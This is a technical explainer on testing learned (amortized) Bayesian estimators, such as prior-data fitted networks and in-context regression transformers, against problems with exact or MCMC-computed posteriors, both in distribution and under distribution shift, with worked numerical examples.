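# Testing learned statistical estimators in and out of distribution on problems with known posteriors

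## Learned estimators and what their training guarantees

A learned estimator is a neural network that takes a whole dataset as input and returns an estimate of an unknown quantity, a probability distribution over its possible values, or a prediction of the next observation. Researchers train the network on many simulated datasets, for which they know the true value of the unknown quantity because they chose it before simulating. The trained network can then analyze a new dataset in a single pass. Conventional Bayesian methods require a new computation for each dataset, often using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the possible parameter values and visit each region in proportion to its probability.

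In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe doing one heavy computation during training so that later answers take very little. Statisticians call this amortisation because the computation spent on training is spread over every later dataset. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) reports answers 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than an MCMC method on one regression problem. However, amortisation has a weaker guarantee than MCMC. A long enough MCMC run converges on the right answer for the dataset in hand, whereas training a network only reduces its average error over the simulated datasets.

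### One example: the mean of a Gaussian

Suppose each observation equals an unknown number θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior $p(\theta)$, which states how plausible each value is before any data arrive, and a likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$, the probability of the dataset $D$ if θ were the true value. Take the prior to be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

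$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the probability of the dataset averaged over the prior, and the limits of training depend on it. For $n$ observations with average $\bar y$, the posterior is Gaussian with mean $n\bar y/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. Four observations averaging 1.5 give a posterior mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.2, because the prior acts like one extra observation at zero. The posterior predictive distribution for a fifth observation averages over the remaining uncertainty about θ. It has the same mean, 1.2, and a variance of 1.2, because the noise in the new observation adds to that uncertainty.

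An estimator's score is its average loss, such as the squared distance from θ, over values of θ drawn from the prior and datasets simulated from each. The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any estimator, including a network of any size, can reach. Here it is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.2 with four observations, while the sample mean has an average loss of 0.25.

### Training on simulated pairs

In each training iteration, the program draws a parameter from a chosen distribution, called the training prior, and uses it to simulate a dataset. The network receives this dataset, called its context, and returns an output. A loss compares the output with the true parameter or with a held-back observation, and a gradient step adjusts the weights. None of these steps computes a posterior. Three families of network are trained this way and differ in what they output.

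Neural posterior estimation returns a distribution over the parameters. Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, used a network that outputs the weights, means and covariances of a mixture of Gaussians, and trained it to give high probability to the parameters that generated each simulated dataset. On a one-parameter toy problem, a network trained on 10,000 simulations from the prior gave good posteriors over a wide range of observations. A second network was trained on 1,800 simulations, most of them with parameters close to those that fitted one particular observation, and was accurate only near that observation.

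Prior-data fitted networks return the posterior predictive distribution directly, without inferring the parameters. Müller and colleagues drew a task from the prior, generated a dataset, hid some of the labels, and trained a transformer (the architecture behind language models) to predict them from the rest of the data. They tested the network on Gaussian processes, a family of random functions whose exact predictive distribution has a formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and training on more datasets brought them closer.

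Transformers trained on regression prompts usually return a single number. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with squared error on 32 million prompts, each containing example inputs and outputs from a random linear function in 20 dimensions, followed by a query input. With 40 noise-free examples, enough to determine the function exactly, the model's normalised error was 0.0006, compared with zero for least squares. With fewer than 20 examples, which are too few to determine the function, the model came close to the best possible prediction, which uses only the part of the function that the examples determine.

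### Why the posterior is the optimum

The agreement with exact Bayes in these experiments follows from the loss. Write $f(D)$ for a network's point estimate. For a fixed dataset, θ varies around its posterior mean with an average deviation of zero, so the cross term drops out and the expected squared loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-f(D))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D)\big]+\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(D)-\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid D])^2\big].$$

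The first term is the Bayes risk, and no choice of $f$ changes it. The second vanishes when $f(D)$ equals the posterior mean. Now let the network return a whole distribution $q(\theta\mid D)$, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid D)\big]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(p(\cdot\mid D))\big]+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid D)\big)\big].$$

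$H$ is the entropy of the exact posterior, which the network also cannot change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. So the posterior minimises the log loss. If we replace θ with a new observation and add its input to the context, the same equation shows that the posterior predictive distribution is the optimum for a prior-data fitted network. The mean of that distribution minimises the squared loss of Garg and colleagues. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) lists the posterior median as the target for absolute error and the posterior mode as the target for 0–1 loss.

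A network can learn posteriors nobody has calculated because each simulated training pair contains a sample from the right posterior. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that drawing θ and then simulating $D$ gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing $D$ and then sampling θ from its posterior given $D$. This works only if the contexts come from the assumed model.

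Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call the KL term for a trained network its amortisation error. This error can reach zero only with unlimited training data, an optimiser that finds the minimum, and a network able to represent the answer. The last condition can fail on ordinary data. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a prior-data fitted network on coins of unknown bias and then gave it contexts containing only heads. The predicted chance of another head should have risen with the number of heads, but it did not change, because that type of transformer averages over its context and cannot count identical examples.

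Even an optimally trained network's output depends on its training prior. Papamakarios and Murray prove that if the simulations draw parameters from $\tilde p(\theta)$ instead of the prior $p(\theta)$, the network learns the posterior multiplied by $\tilde p(\theta)/p(\theta)$ and rescaled. In the Gaussian example, the correct output for those four observations is 1.2 under a training prior with variance 1 and about 1.5 under one with variance 100.

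### Impossible datasets and rare ones

Both derivations average over $D$, so each dataset counts in proportion to $p(D)$. If $p(D)=0$, the network's output for that dataset doesn't affect the loss, even with infinite training data. Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior there either, because it would divide by zero. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore state that the optimum is unique only up to sets of probability zero. They write that the architecture's own tendencies determine the output on contexts outside the training distribution's support.

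Such contexts are easy to make by accident. Garg and colleagues trained on noise-free linear functions, so a context with more than 20 noisy examples fits no linear function and has probability zero. Their transformer mostly stayed close to least squares there, but the loss did not require this, so the behaviour comes from transformers and their optimisers. In the 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on inputs that were always exactly 0 or exactly 1. All of them classified both values well, but between 0 and 1 their outputs depended on the random seed until the experimenters added a little noise to the training inputs, which gave values in the gap some probability. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the same argument about language models. If every training string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, the loss does not determine how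 a model should continue "abaa", and models with equal test loss do continue such prompts differently.

In theory, a rare dataset has a well-defined posterior, and the ideal minimiser returns that posterior. But if a set of datasets has a total probability of one in a million, the average loss divides the error on them by a million, and a run of 32 million contexts would contain only about 32 of them. Reizinger and colleagues describe this situation with the term ε-non-identifiable, which applies to a property of a distribution if another distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks it. They prove that in-context learning can be such a property, because for any ε and a long enough prompt, some model within ε of the training distribution answers that prompt incorrectly.

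In practice, the distinction between impossible and rare datasets is not sharp, because a finite training run may contain neither. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) used a ten-dimensional version of the Gaussian example, with one observation per dataset, in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. The exact posterior variance is 0.5 in every coordinate, whatever the observation. For observations near 2 in each coordinate, the standard network's posterior had already collapsed to zero width, yet about 3% of datasets simulated from that prior lie at least as far out. A collapse on 3% of datasets should raise the expected loss considerably, so limited training data is a more likely cause than rarity alone.

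Two other results link the error more closely to how often similar cases appeared in training. In *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), the worst of four test results was for an observation so extreme that only 0.12% of the two million training observations lay farther out, although its posterior was the widest of the four. Hülskamp and colleagues compared their networks with a large MCMC computation and found small gaps overall. The gaps appeared at small context sizes when training drew sizes uniformly, and at large ones when training favoured small contexts.

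Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge and senior author on the Reizinger paper, gives a simple example of this puzzle in *A Research Question*. A sequence model is trained on flips of two coins, one landing heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, and is then tested on flips of a fair coin. The prior gives a fair coin no weight, but it gives every finite sequence of flips a positive probability, so exact Bayes still has a definite answer. With equal prior weights, the odds between the coins are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and exact Bayes predicts heads with probability very close to 2/3. The correct probability is 1/2, which an even mixture of the two coins would predict.

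In this symmetric case, the posterior is concentrated on one component most of the time, but it swings between the two as the lead shifts between heads and tails. Huszár writes that it contracts to a single component, which does happen in an asymmetric version in the 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues. With coins at 0.3 and 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.6, and exact Bayes gets worse as fair flips accumulate.

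Huszár leaves open whether the network would give the same wrong answer as Bayes, do better than Bayes, or output something meaningless. The length of the context matters a great deal. About 1% of training sequences of 100 flips contain between 45 and 55 heads, which is plenty for a network to learn the Bayesian response. Among sequences of 400 flips, only about one in a million has heads in the same proportion, so a network could do any of the three and its training loss would barely change.

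A known posterior lets a tester tell a hard problem from a bad estimator, which the estimator's error alone does not. Hülskamp and colleagues separate the error that even exact Bayesian inference makes, because a finite context leaves the task uncertain, from the amortisation error that the network adds. In the Gaussian example, with θ = 4 and four observations at a time, a network might have a mean squared error of 0.80, four times the Bayes risk. The exact posterior mean also has an error of 0.80 at that value, 0.64 of it from the pull towards zero, so the network may match the posterior mean perfectly and the high error may come from the prior, which gives values near 4 very little weight. An error of 0.25 would mean that the network had departed from the posterior mean and was more accurate at this value as a result.

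## Choosing a problem whose posterior can be computed

Estimating a Gaussian mean is too easy to be much of a test, because a network only has to average its inputs and shrink the result. Several harder problems also have computable posteriors, and each exposes different mistakes. Because the tester writes the simulator, the correct answer can usually still be computed when the inputs, the noise or the prior change.

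### Linear regression with a Gaussian prior

To generate a dataset, draw a weight vector $w$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_w$ and identity covariance, choose inputs $x_i$, and set $y_i=w^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, derive a Gaussian posterior with covariance and mean

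$$\Sigma=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+I\Big)^{-1},\qquad m=\Sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y+\mu_w\Big).$$

For a new input $x_*$, the posterior predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean $x_*^\top m$ and variance $\sigma^2+x_*^\top\Sigma x_*$. When $\mu_w=0$, the posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Estimating a Gaussian mean is the special case with one weight and every input equal to 1.

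This problem can be used to test most distribution shifts. New inputs change $X$, a new prior mean changes $\mu_w$ and more noise changes $\sigma^2$, but the exact answer still takes one matrix inversion. The problem can also be used to test whole predictive distributions. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a transformer on regressions with three weights and six examples. Its predictions had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact ones (a nat is about 1.44 bits), against 0.22 for a plain feedforward network of matched size. Both networks returned probabilities for 41 bins between −5 and 5. Under the paper's prior, between 1% and 2% of outputs fall outside that range, so the bins add error, which a tester should calculate before attributing the divergence to the network.

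Linear regression also has two limitations as a test. The outputs $y$ do not appear in $\Sigma$, so a network could learn the correct uncertainty from the inputs alone. The posterior has only one peak, so the problem cannot test whether a network can represent two competing explanations of the same data.

### Regression with a finite set of weight vectors

A small change to the prior produces several peaks. Draw $w$ with equal probability from a fixed list $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ and keep the rest of the regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the posterior mean as an average of the list, weighted by likelihood:

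$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i w^{(i)}\,e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2.$$

The same shortcut works outside regression. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a uniform prior over finitely many training tasks in all three of its experimental settings, which turns the integral in Bayes' rule into a finite sum.

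This problem is mainly useful for telling two priors apart. Suppose the list contains only 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains one observation, $y=0.2$ at $x=1$. The weights are 0.83 and 0.17, so the exact estimate is 0.66. Ridge regression, which is exact under a standard Gaussian prior, gives 0.16. One context is therefore enough to show which prior a network's output reflects, and Raventós and colleagues used this difference to study when transformers go beyond their training tasks. The weighted average approaches ridge regression as the list grows, but the gap widens again in higher dimensions. On shifted data every exponential may round to zero, so the program should subtract the smallest $S_i$ from every $S_i$ before computing the exponentials.

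### Poisson means under a known prior

Count data give an exact answer for a prior of any shape. Draw a rate θ from a prior π on the positive numbers, then draw a count $X$ from a Poisson distribution with mean θ. The posterior mean, in the form used by Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid X=x]=(x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)},\qquad f(x)=\int \frac{e^{-\theta}\theta^x}{x!}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

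Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the count $x$, averaged over the prior. The formula holds because θ times the Poisson probability of $x$ equals $x+1$ times the Poisson probability of $x+1$. With an exponential prior of mean 1, $f(x)=2^{-(x+1)}$ and the estimate is $(x+1)/2$, so a count of 9 gives 5. For other priors, $f(x)$ is a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate to high precision. Teh and colleagues score an estimator by its regret, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of this formula.

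A prior with gaps or spikes makes the correct estimate nonlinear in the observed count in ways that ridge regression never requires. But when the prior is known, the other counts carry no information about a given θ, so the problem does not test whether a network can combine evidence across its context. Teh and colleagues made the network infer the prior from the other counts. The formula then gives only a lower bound on the error, because the exact answer also averages over possible priors. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a transformer comes close to this exact answer.

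### Classification by likelihood ratio

If two classes are equally common and have known distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, the log-odds of class 1 for a point $x$ equal the log-likelihood ratio, $\log p_1(x)-\log p_0(x)$. The best classifier picks class 1 when this number is positive. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) builds two Gaussian tasks around this rule, and the network receives only labelled examples in each.

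In the first task, the classes have means $k-\mu$ and $k+\mu$ and unit variance, where μ is a random direction of length 1 and $k$ a random shift. The ratio is $2\mu^\top(x-k)$, so the boundary is flat. In the second, both classes have mean zero and their standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ differ. In $d$ dimensions the ratio is

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\Big)-d\log\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

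which depends only on the distance from the origin. Together the tasks test whether one architecture can learn both a linear rule and a quadratic one.

A two-layer transformer was 83.0% accurate on the variance task, compared with 84.0% for the optimal rule with the true parameters. On the shifted-mean task, the transformer scored 78.3% and the optimal rule 84.6%. The transformer's output on that task had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ratio, which fell to 0.57 when Chaudhry and Gadkari made the random shifts much larger than in training.

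The comparison rule in this study sets a ceiling on performance because it uses the true parameters, which the network is not given. The six-point gap therefore includes both the network's error and the uncertainty that any method would have with a finite context. A tester can instead compute the exact Bayesian answer for both tasks. In the variance task, the posterior for each class's variance depends only on that class's examples, so two one-dimensional integrals are enough. In the shifted-mean task, $k$ integrates out as a Gaussian, which leaves a von Mises–Fisher posterior for μ, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere whose normalising constant has a formula.

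Accuracy is also a weak measure here because it depends only on the sign of the log-odds. On the variance task, the network ranked points almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98), but the ordinary correlation between its estimates and the true ratio was only 0.60. A test of the probabilities should compare them directly with the exact ones.

### The bijection wind tunnel

Agarwal and colleagues call their tests Bayesian wind tunnels, because they place a network in a controlled setting where the exact posterior is available at every step. In the first, the program draws a random bijection, a one-to-one matching, between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. It reveals the pairs one at a time and asks for the output of each new input. After $k-1$ revealed pairs, the $V-k+1$ unused outputs are equally likely, so the exact entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is

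$$H(k)=\log_2(V-k+1)\ \text{bits}.$$

With $V=20$, the entropy starts at 4.32 bits and reaches 1 bit when two outputs remain. The first revealed pair removes only 0.07 bits and each later pair removes more, whereas the paper describes a drop of one bit per pair.

A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched this entropy with a mean absolute error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections. A network that spread its probability evenly over ten wrong outputs would have the right entropy whenever ten outputs remained, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact distribution, which was about 0.0008 nats.

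The hypothesis space is so large that a network could not solve the test problems by storing every training example and looking up the answer. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible bijections. Training ran for 150,000 steps with 64 fresh sequences each, or 9.6 million sequences. The chance that any of the 2,000 test bijections appeared among them is less than one in 100 million.

This argument is weaker for short contexts. Two revealed pairs can form only 144,400 different contexts, so each appeared about 66 times in training. Four pairs can form about 13.5 billion, so a lookup table would nearly always fail. The evidence against memorisation therefore comes from the later positions. Even there, the correct rule is only to exclude the used outputs and divide the probability equally among the rest, so the task never requires a network to weigh one plausible explanation against another.

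Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, added that requirement. Their program first tosses a fair coin to choose between an arbitrary bijection of 16 symbols and a rotation, which adds one fixed number to every input and wraps round at 16. If $k$ revealed pairs all fit the same rotation, then

$$P(\text{rotation}\mid D)=\frac{1}{1+(16-k)!/15!},$$

which is 0.5 after one pair, 0.94 after two and 0.995 after three. A transformer of 2.8 million parameters matched the exact entropy to within 0.12 bits on average, and one of 152 million to within 0.005.

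They then renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied the ordering in a header. Renaming doesn't change the Bayesian answer, but the small network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the renaming was the same across all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks also failed, with an error of about 1.1 bits, when the structured class contained rules of the form $ax+b$, even with ordinary integers. All of these tests used data from the training distribution. A network may therefore never learn a problem whose posterior has an easy formula, so it has to be tested in distribution before any shift is introduced.

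### Hidden Markov state tracking

The second wind tunnel requires a network to update its answer as the world changes. A hidden Markov model has a state that the observer cannot see. At each step the state changes at random according to a transition matrix $T$ and emits a visible symbol according to an emission matrix $E$. Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols, and drew new matrices for every sequence. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ given the first $t$ symbols $o_1,\dots,o_t$. The forward recursion computes it exactly in two steps:

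$$p_t(s)=\sum_r b_{t-1}(r)\,T(r\to s),\qquad b_t(s)=\frac{p_t(s)\,E(o_t\mid s)}{\sum_r p_t(r)\,E(o_t\mid r)}.$$

The first step applies the transition matrix to the previous probabilities. The second multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the new symbol in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Applying $T$ and then $E$ to these probabilities gives the distribution of the next symbol. The paper gives the network's target as the hidden state in one place and the next symbol in another, so anyone repeating the test has to choose between them.

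Each sequence starts with a header that gives $T$ and $E$, so the problem tests filtering (tracking a state under a known model) and not whether a network can learn the model from data. If the matrices were unknown, this recursion would no longer give the exact posterior.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences with 20 predictions and tested it on sequences with 20, 30 and 50. The mean entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 predictions, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. If the first 20 positions keep their original error in the 30-prediction test, the next ten must average about 0.04 bits, roughly 500 times as much. That is small next to the maximum entropy of 2.3 bits, but it is a clear loss of accuracy outside the training range. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth in error as strong evidence that the transformer learned a recursion that works at any position, but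 the averages suggest a weaker conclusion.

A second transformer, trained without attention in its top two layers, had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions, but 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50, about 60 times that of the full network. Both networks would have looked excellent if tested only at the training length. In a separate check, swapping the names of the hidden states throughout the matrices left the full network's error unchanged, as Bayes' rule requires.

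For this task, the paper reports a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018, which cannot both be right. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats limits it to about 0.007.

The same study compared four architectures. Mamba and the LSTM both read a sequence step by step and compress it into a fixed-size memory, but Mamba adjusts its memory updates more flexibly to each input. In a third task, the networks had to recall which of 256 targets belonged to a given cue.

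| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM had the most parameters, so size does not explain its failures. Its success on bijections fits the simplicity of that task, which requires only a running list of used outputs. Mamba's lead on state tracking is less secure, because tuning can change the error far more than the twofold difference between architectures. The transformer in this comparison had about 650 times the error of the other transformer of nearly the same size, which Agarwal and colleagues had optimised for the task.

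### When a sampler has to supply the answer

Logistic regression keeps the Gaussian prior on the weights, but the output is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is $1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$. The posterior has no closed form, so testers use a long MCMC run as the reference. Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 draws with the No-U-Turn sampler, an MCMC method that uses gradients to make long moves. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar comparisons by Reuter and colleagues on generalised linear models and Gaussian mixtures.

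Such a reference has its own error, which must be much smaller than the network's. In one logistic regression test by Zhu and colleagues, the KL divergence from the reference was 0.0014 for a shorter run of 1,000 draws and 0.0051 for the network. This kind of sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of draws, so the reference was probably within about 0.0001 of the exact answer, accurate enough to judge this network. If the 1,000-draw run had been the reference, about a fifth of the measured gap would have come from the sampler.

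In another of their experiments, the network and the MCMC sampler both had to infer the prior from ten related datasets. The network's divergence from an answer computed with the true prior was 0.0014, against 0.0025 for MCMC with 1,000 draws. Exact Bayesian inference cannot do worse on average than a network with the same information, so MCMC's larger divergence is probably due to sampling error. When a network appears more accurate than its reference on in-distribution data, the tester should suspect an error in the reference.

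*posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of posteriors for testing inference software. It ranks known expectations above independent draws and accepts MCMC draws only as a last resort and after checks. A sensible first check is to run the sampler on linear regression, where comparing its draws with the posterior formula exposes coding errors.

The next step is to run at least four chains from different starting points and compute $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using the draws only if an improved version of $\hat R$ is below 1.01. The older version can miss serious failures: in an example from *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), it was exactly 1, but cutting each chain in half and comparing the halves gave 1.56. Zhu and colleagues ran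 only one chain, which cannot reveal a peak it never visited. That carries little risk in logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, where the posterior has one peak, but it would be a serious weakness for a small neural network, whose posterior can have many. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so the chains' predictions should match even if their weights differ.

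Successive draws resemble each other, so the tester also needs to check the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. A common default, repeated in *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022), is to require more than 400. At 400, the standard error of a posterior mean is a twentieth of the posterior standard deviation, which is too large to judge a good network. If the network's mean is off by δ posterior standard deviations, reducing the reference's standard error to a tenth of that takes about $100/\delta^2$ effective draws, or 40,000 when δ is 0.05.

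Some posteriors can't be sampled accurately, however long the sampler runs in practice. Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a funnel, a posterior that narrows so sharply in one region that several standard samplers fail to cover it. Rewriting the model in different parameters can remove the problem, and their collection uses a rewritten model as the reference for one such case. They also recommend checking the average of each squared parameter, because a sampler can estimate the means very well but the variances poorly.

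Simulation-based calibration checks the whole procedure. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset, runs the sampler and records where the true parameter ranks among the sampler's draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. But this check averages over datasets simulated from the prior, just as a network's training loss does, so a sampler can pass and still fail on shifted data. For the shifted datasets, the tester should repeat the chain checks and run the reference twice with different random seeds. The distance between the two runs, in the same error measure as the network's, shows how small a network error the test can detect.

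### Exactness against realism

| Aim of the test | Problem | Source of the correct answer | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in inputs, noise or prior mean | Linear regression | Formula | One peak, and a width that ignores the outputs |
| Telling two priors apart | Finite set of weight vectors | Finite sum | Every task is on a known list |
| Unusual prior shapes | Poisson means | One-dimensional integral | No need to combine observations |
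| Linear and curved class boundaries | Gaussian classification | Formula or short integrals | Two Gaussian classes |
| Elimination without memorisation | Bijection | Formula | No weighing of evidence |
| Contexts longer than in training | Hidden Markov tracking | Recursion | The network receives the model |
| Behaviour closer to practical models | Logistic regression or a small neural network | Long MCMC runs | The reference has its own error |

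Linear regression is usually the best first test, because its posterior is exact under nearly every shift and takes little compute. A more realistic problem that needs MCMC is worth using when the failure of interest, such as a network merging two peaks into one, cannot occur in a simple problem. It is a poor choice when the network is so accurate that the sampler's error would hide the network's error. Where the same shift makes sense in both linear and logistic regression, running both is useful because sampler error cannot explain a failure in the exact linear problem. If a failure appears only in the logistic problem, where MCMC is used, the chains should be checked again.

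## Choosing the shift and the estimators to compare against

When test data come from the same process as the training data, the exact Bayes estimator under the training prior has the lowest possible average error, so a tester can compare a network against it alone. After a shift, several estimators are reasonable comparisons, and the same network can look excellent against one and poor against another.

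*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines a task distribution shift in linear regression as drawing the test weights from a different prior than the training weights. A new task with weights drawn from the training prior is therefore still an in-distribution test.

### Four reference estimators

**Exact Bayes under the training prior** is the function that an ideal network learns. Comparing a network with it on shifted data shows whether the network still performs the calculation that training rewarded, but not whether the output is accurate, because the training prior no longer describes the tasks. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used this reference for a transformer that predicts both an output and its own uncertainty. The transformer's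 predictions agreed with the reference in distribution but diverged from it when the noise level moved far from the training range. The paper concludes that a matching in-distribution loss does not establish that a network performs Bayesian inference.

**Exact Bayes under the test prior** has the lowest average error of any estimator on the shifted tasks. It also uses information that the network never received, so a network with higher error is not necessarily at fault. The regret in the Poisson experiments is the network's average error in excess of this reference, which *Universal priors* writes as the average squared distance between the network's estimate and the exact Bayes estimate.

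**Hierarchical Bayes** treats the prior as unknown, giving its mean or width a distribution, called a hyperprior, and updating that distribution from the data. This is the fair comparison for a network that has to infer the prior at test time. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used an MCMC sampler that inferred the prior from related datasets. Hierarchical Bayes also has a limited range, set by the hyperprior. Theirs restricted the prior mean to between −8 and 8, so in a test with a mean of 12 the sampler could never reach the true value, however many datasets it was given. Empirical Bayes, a related method that needs less computation, estimates the prior from the data and then treats the estimate as certain, which is risky when there are few datasets.

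**Maximum likelihood** uses no prior. It picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, which is the sample mean in the Gaussian example and least squares in linear regression. If a network does worse than this, its learned prior is making its estimates worse. The comparison needs care when the context has fewer examples than weights, because infinitely many weight vectors then fit equally well. Software usually returns the shortest one, which pulls the answer towards zero much as a prior would.

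An estimator trained on several kinds of function calls for two more references: exact Bayes under the whole mixture, and exact Bayes given the kind of function. The gap between their errors is the extra error from not knowing the kind of function. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, compared both with a transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regressions. The transformer stayed close to the mixture reference, and after a few examples its error approached that of the reference given the kind of function.

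### A worked example

In the earlier Gaussian mean example, let the training prior be $N(0,1)$ and the test prior $N(3,1)$, with four observations that have unit noise and average $\bar y$. The exact posterior mean is $0.8\bar y$ under the training prior and $0.8\bar y+0.6$ under the test prior, because the test prior acts like an extra observation at 3 instead of at 0.

Any estimator that multiplies the sample mean by a constant $c$ has the squared error

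$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-c\bar y)^2\big]=\frac{c^2}{4}+(1-c)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta^2].$$

The first term comes from noise in the observations and the second from shrinking the estimate towards zero. The average of $\theta^2$ is 1 under the training prior and 10 under the test prior (the squared mean, 9, plus the variance, 1). For $c=0.8$ the error is therefore 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 in distribution and 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56 under the shift.

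For hierarchical Bayes, suppose the prior has variance 1 and an unknown mean with hyperprior $N(0,9)$. Given a single dataset, this is the same as one wide prior with variance 10, and the estimator multiplies $\bar y$ by 0.976. Given 20 more datasets of four observations, each with its own θ drawn from the same prior, the estimator can estimate the prior mean quite precisely. The last two rows of the table show imperfect networks that learned to multiply $\bar y$ by 0.7 and 0.9.

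| Estimator | Error in distribution | Error under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes, training prior | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Exact Bayes, test prior | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, one dataset | 0.239 | 0.244 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, 20 related datasets | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Sample mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Network multiplying by 0.7 | 0.2125 | 1.0225 |
| Network multiplying by 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.3025 |

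The two networks are indistinguishable by their in-distribution loss, yet under the shift one has more than three times the error of the other. This happens because the training loss is flat around its minimum, while the shifted loss is sloped there. If a network multiplies by $0.8+\delta$, its in-distribution error rises by $1.25\delta^2$, whereas its shifted error changes by about $-3.6\delta$. When $\delta = \pm 0.01$, the in-distribution error rises by only 0.000125, which few tests would detect, but the shifted error changes by about $\mp 0.036$, nearly 300 times as much.

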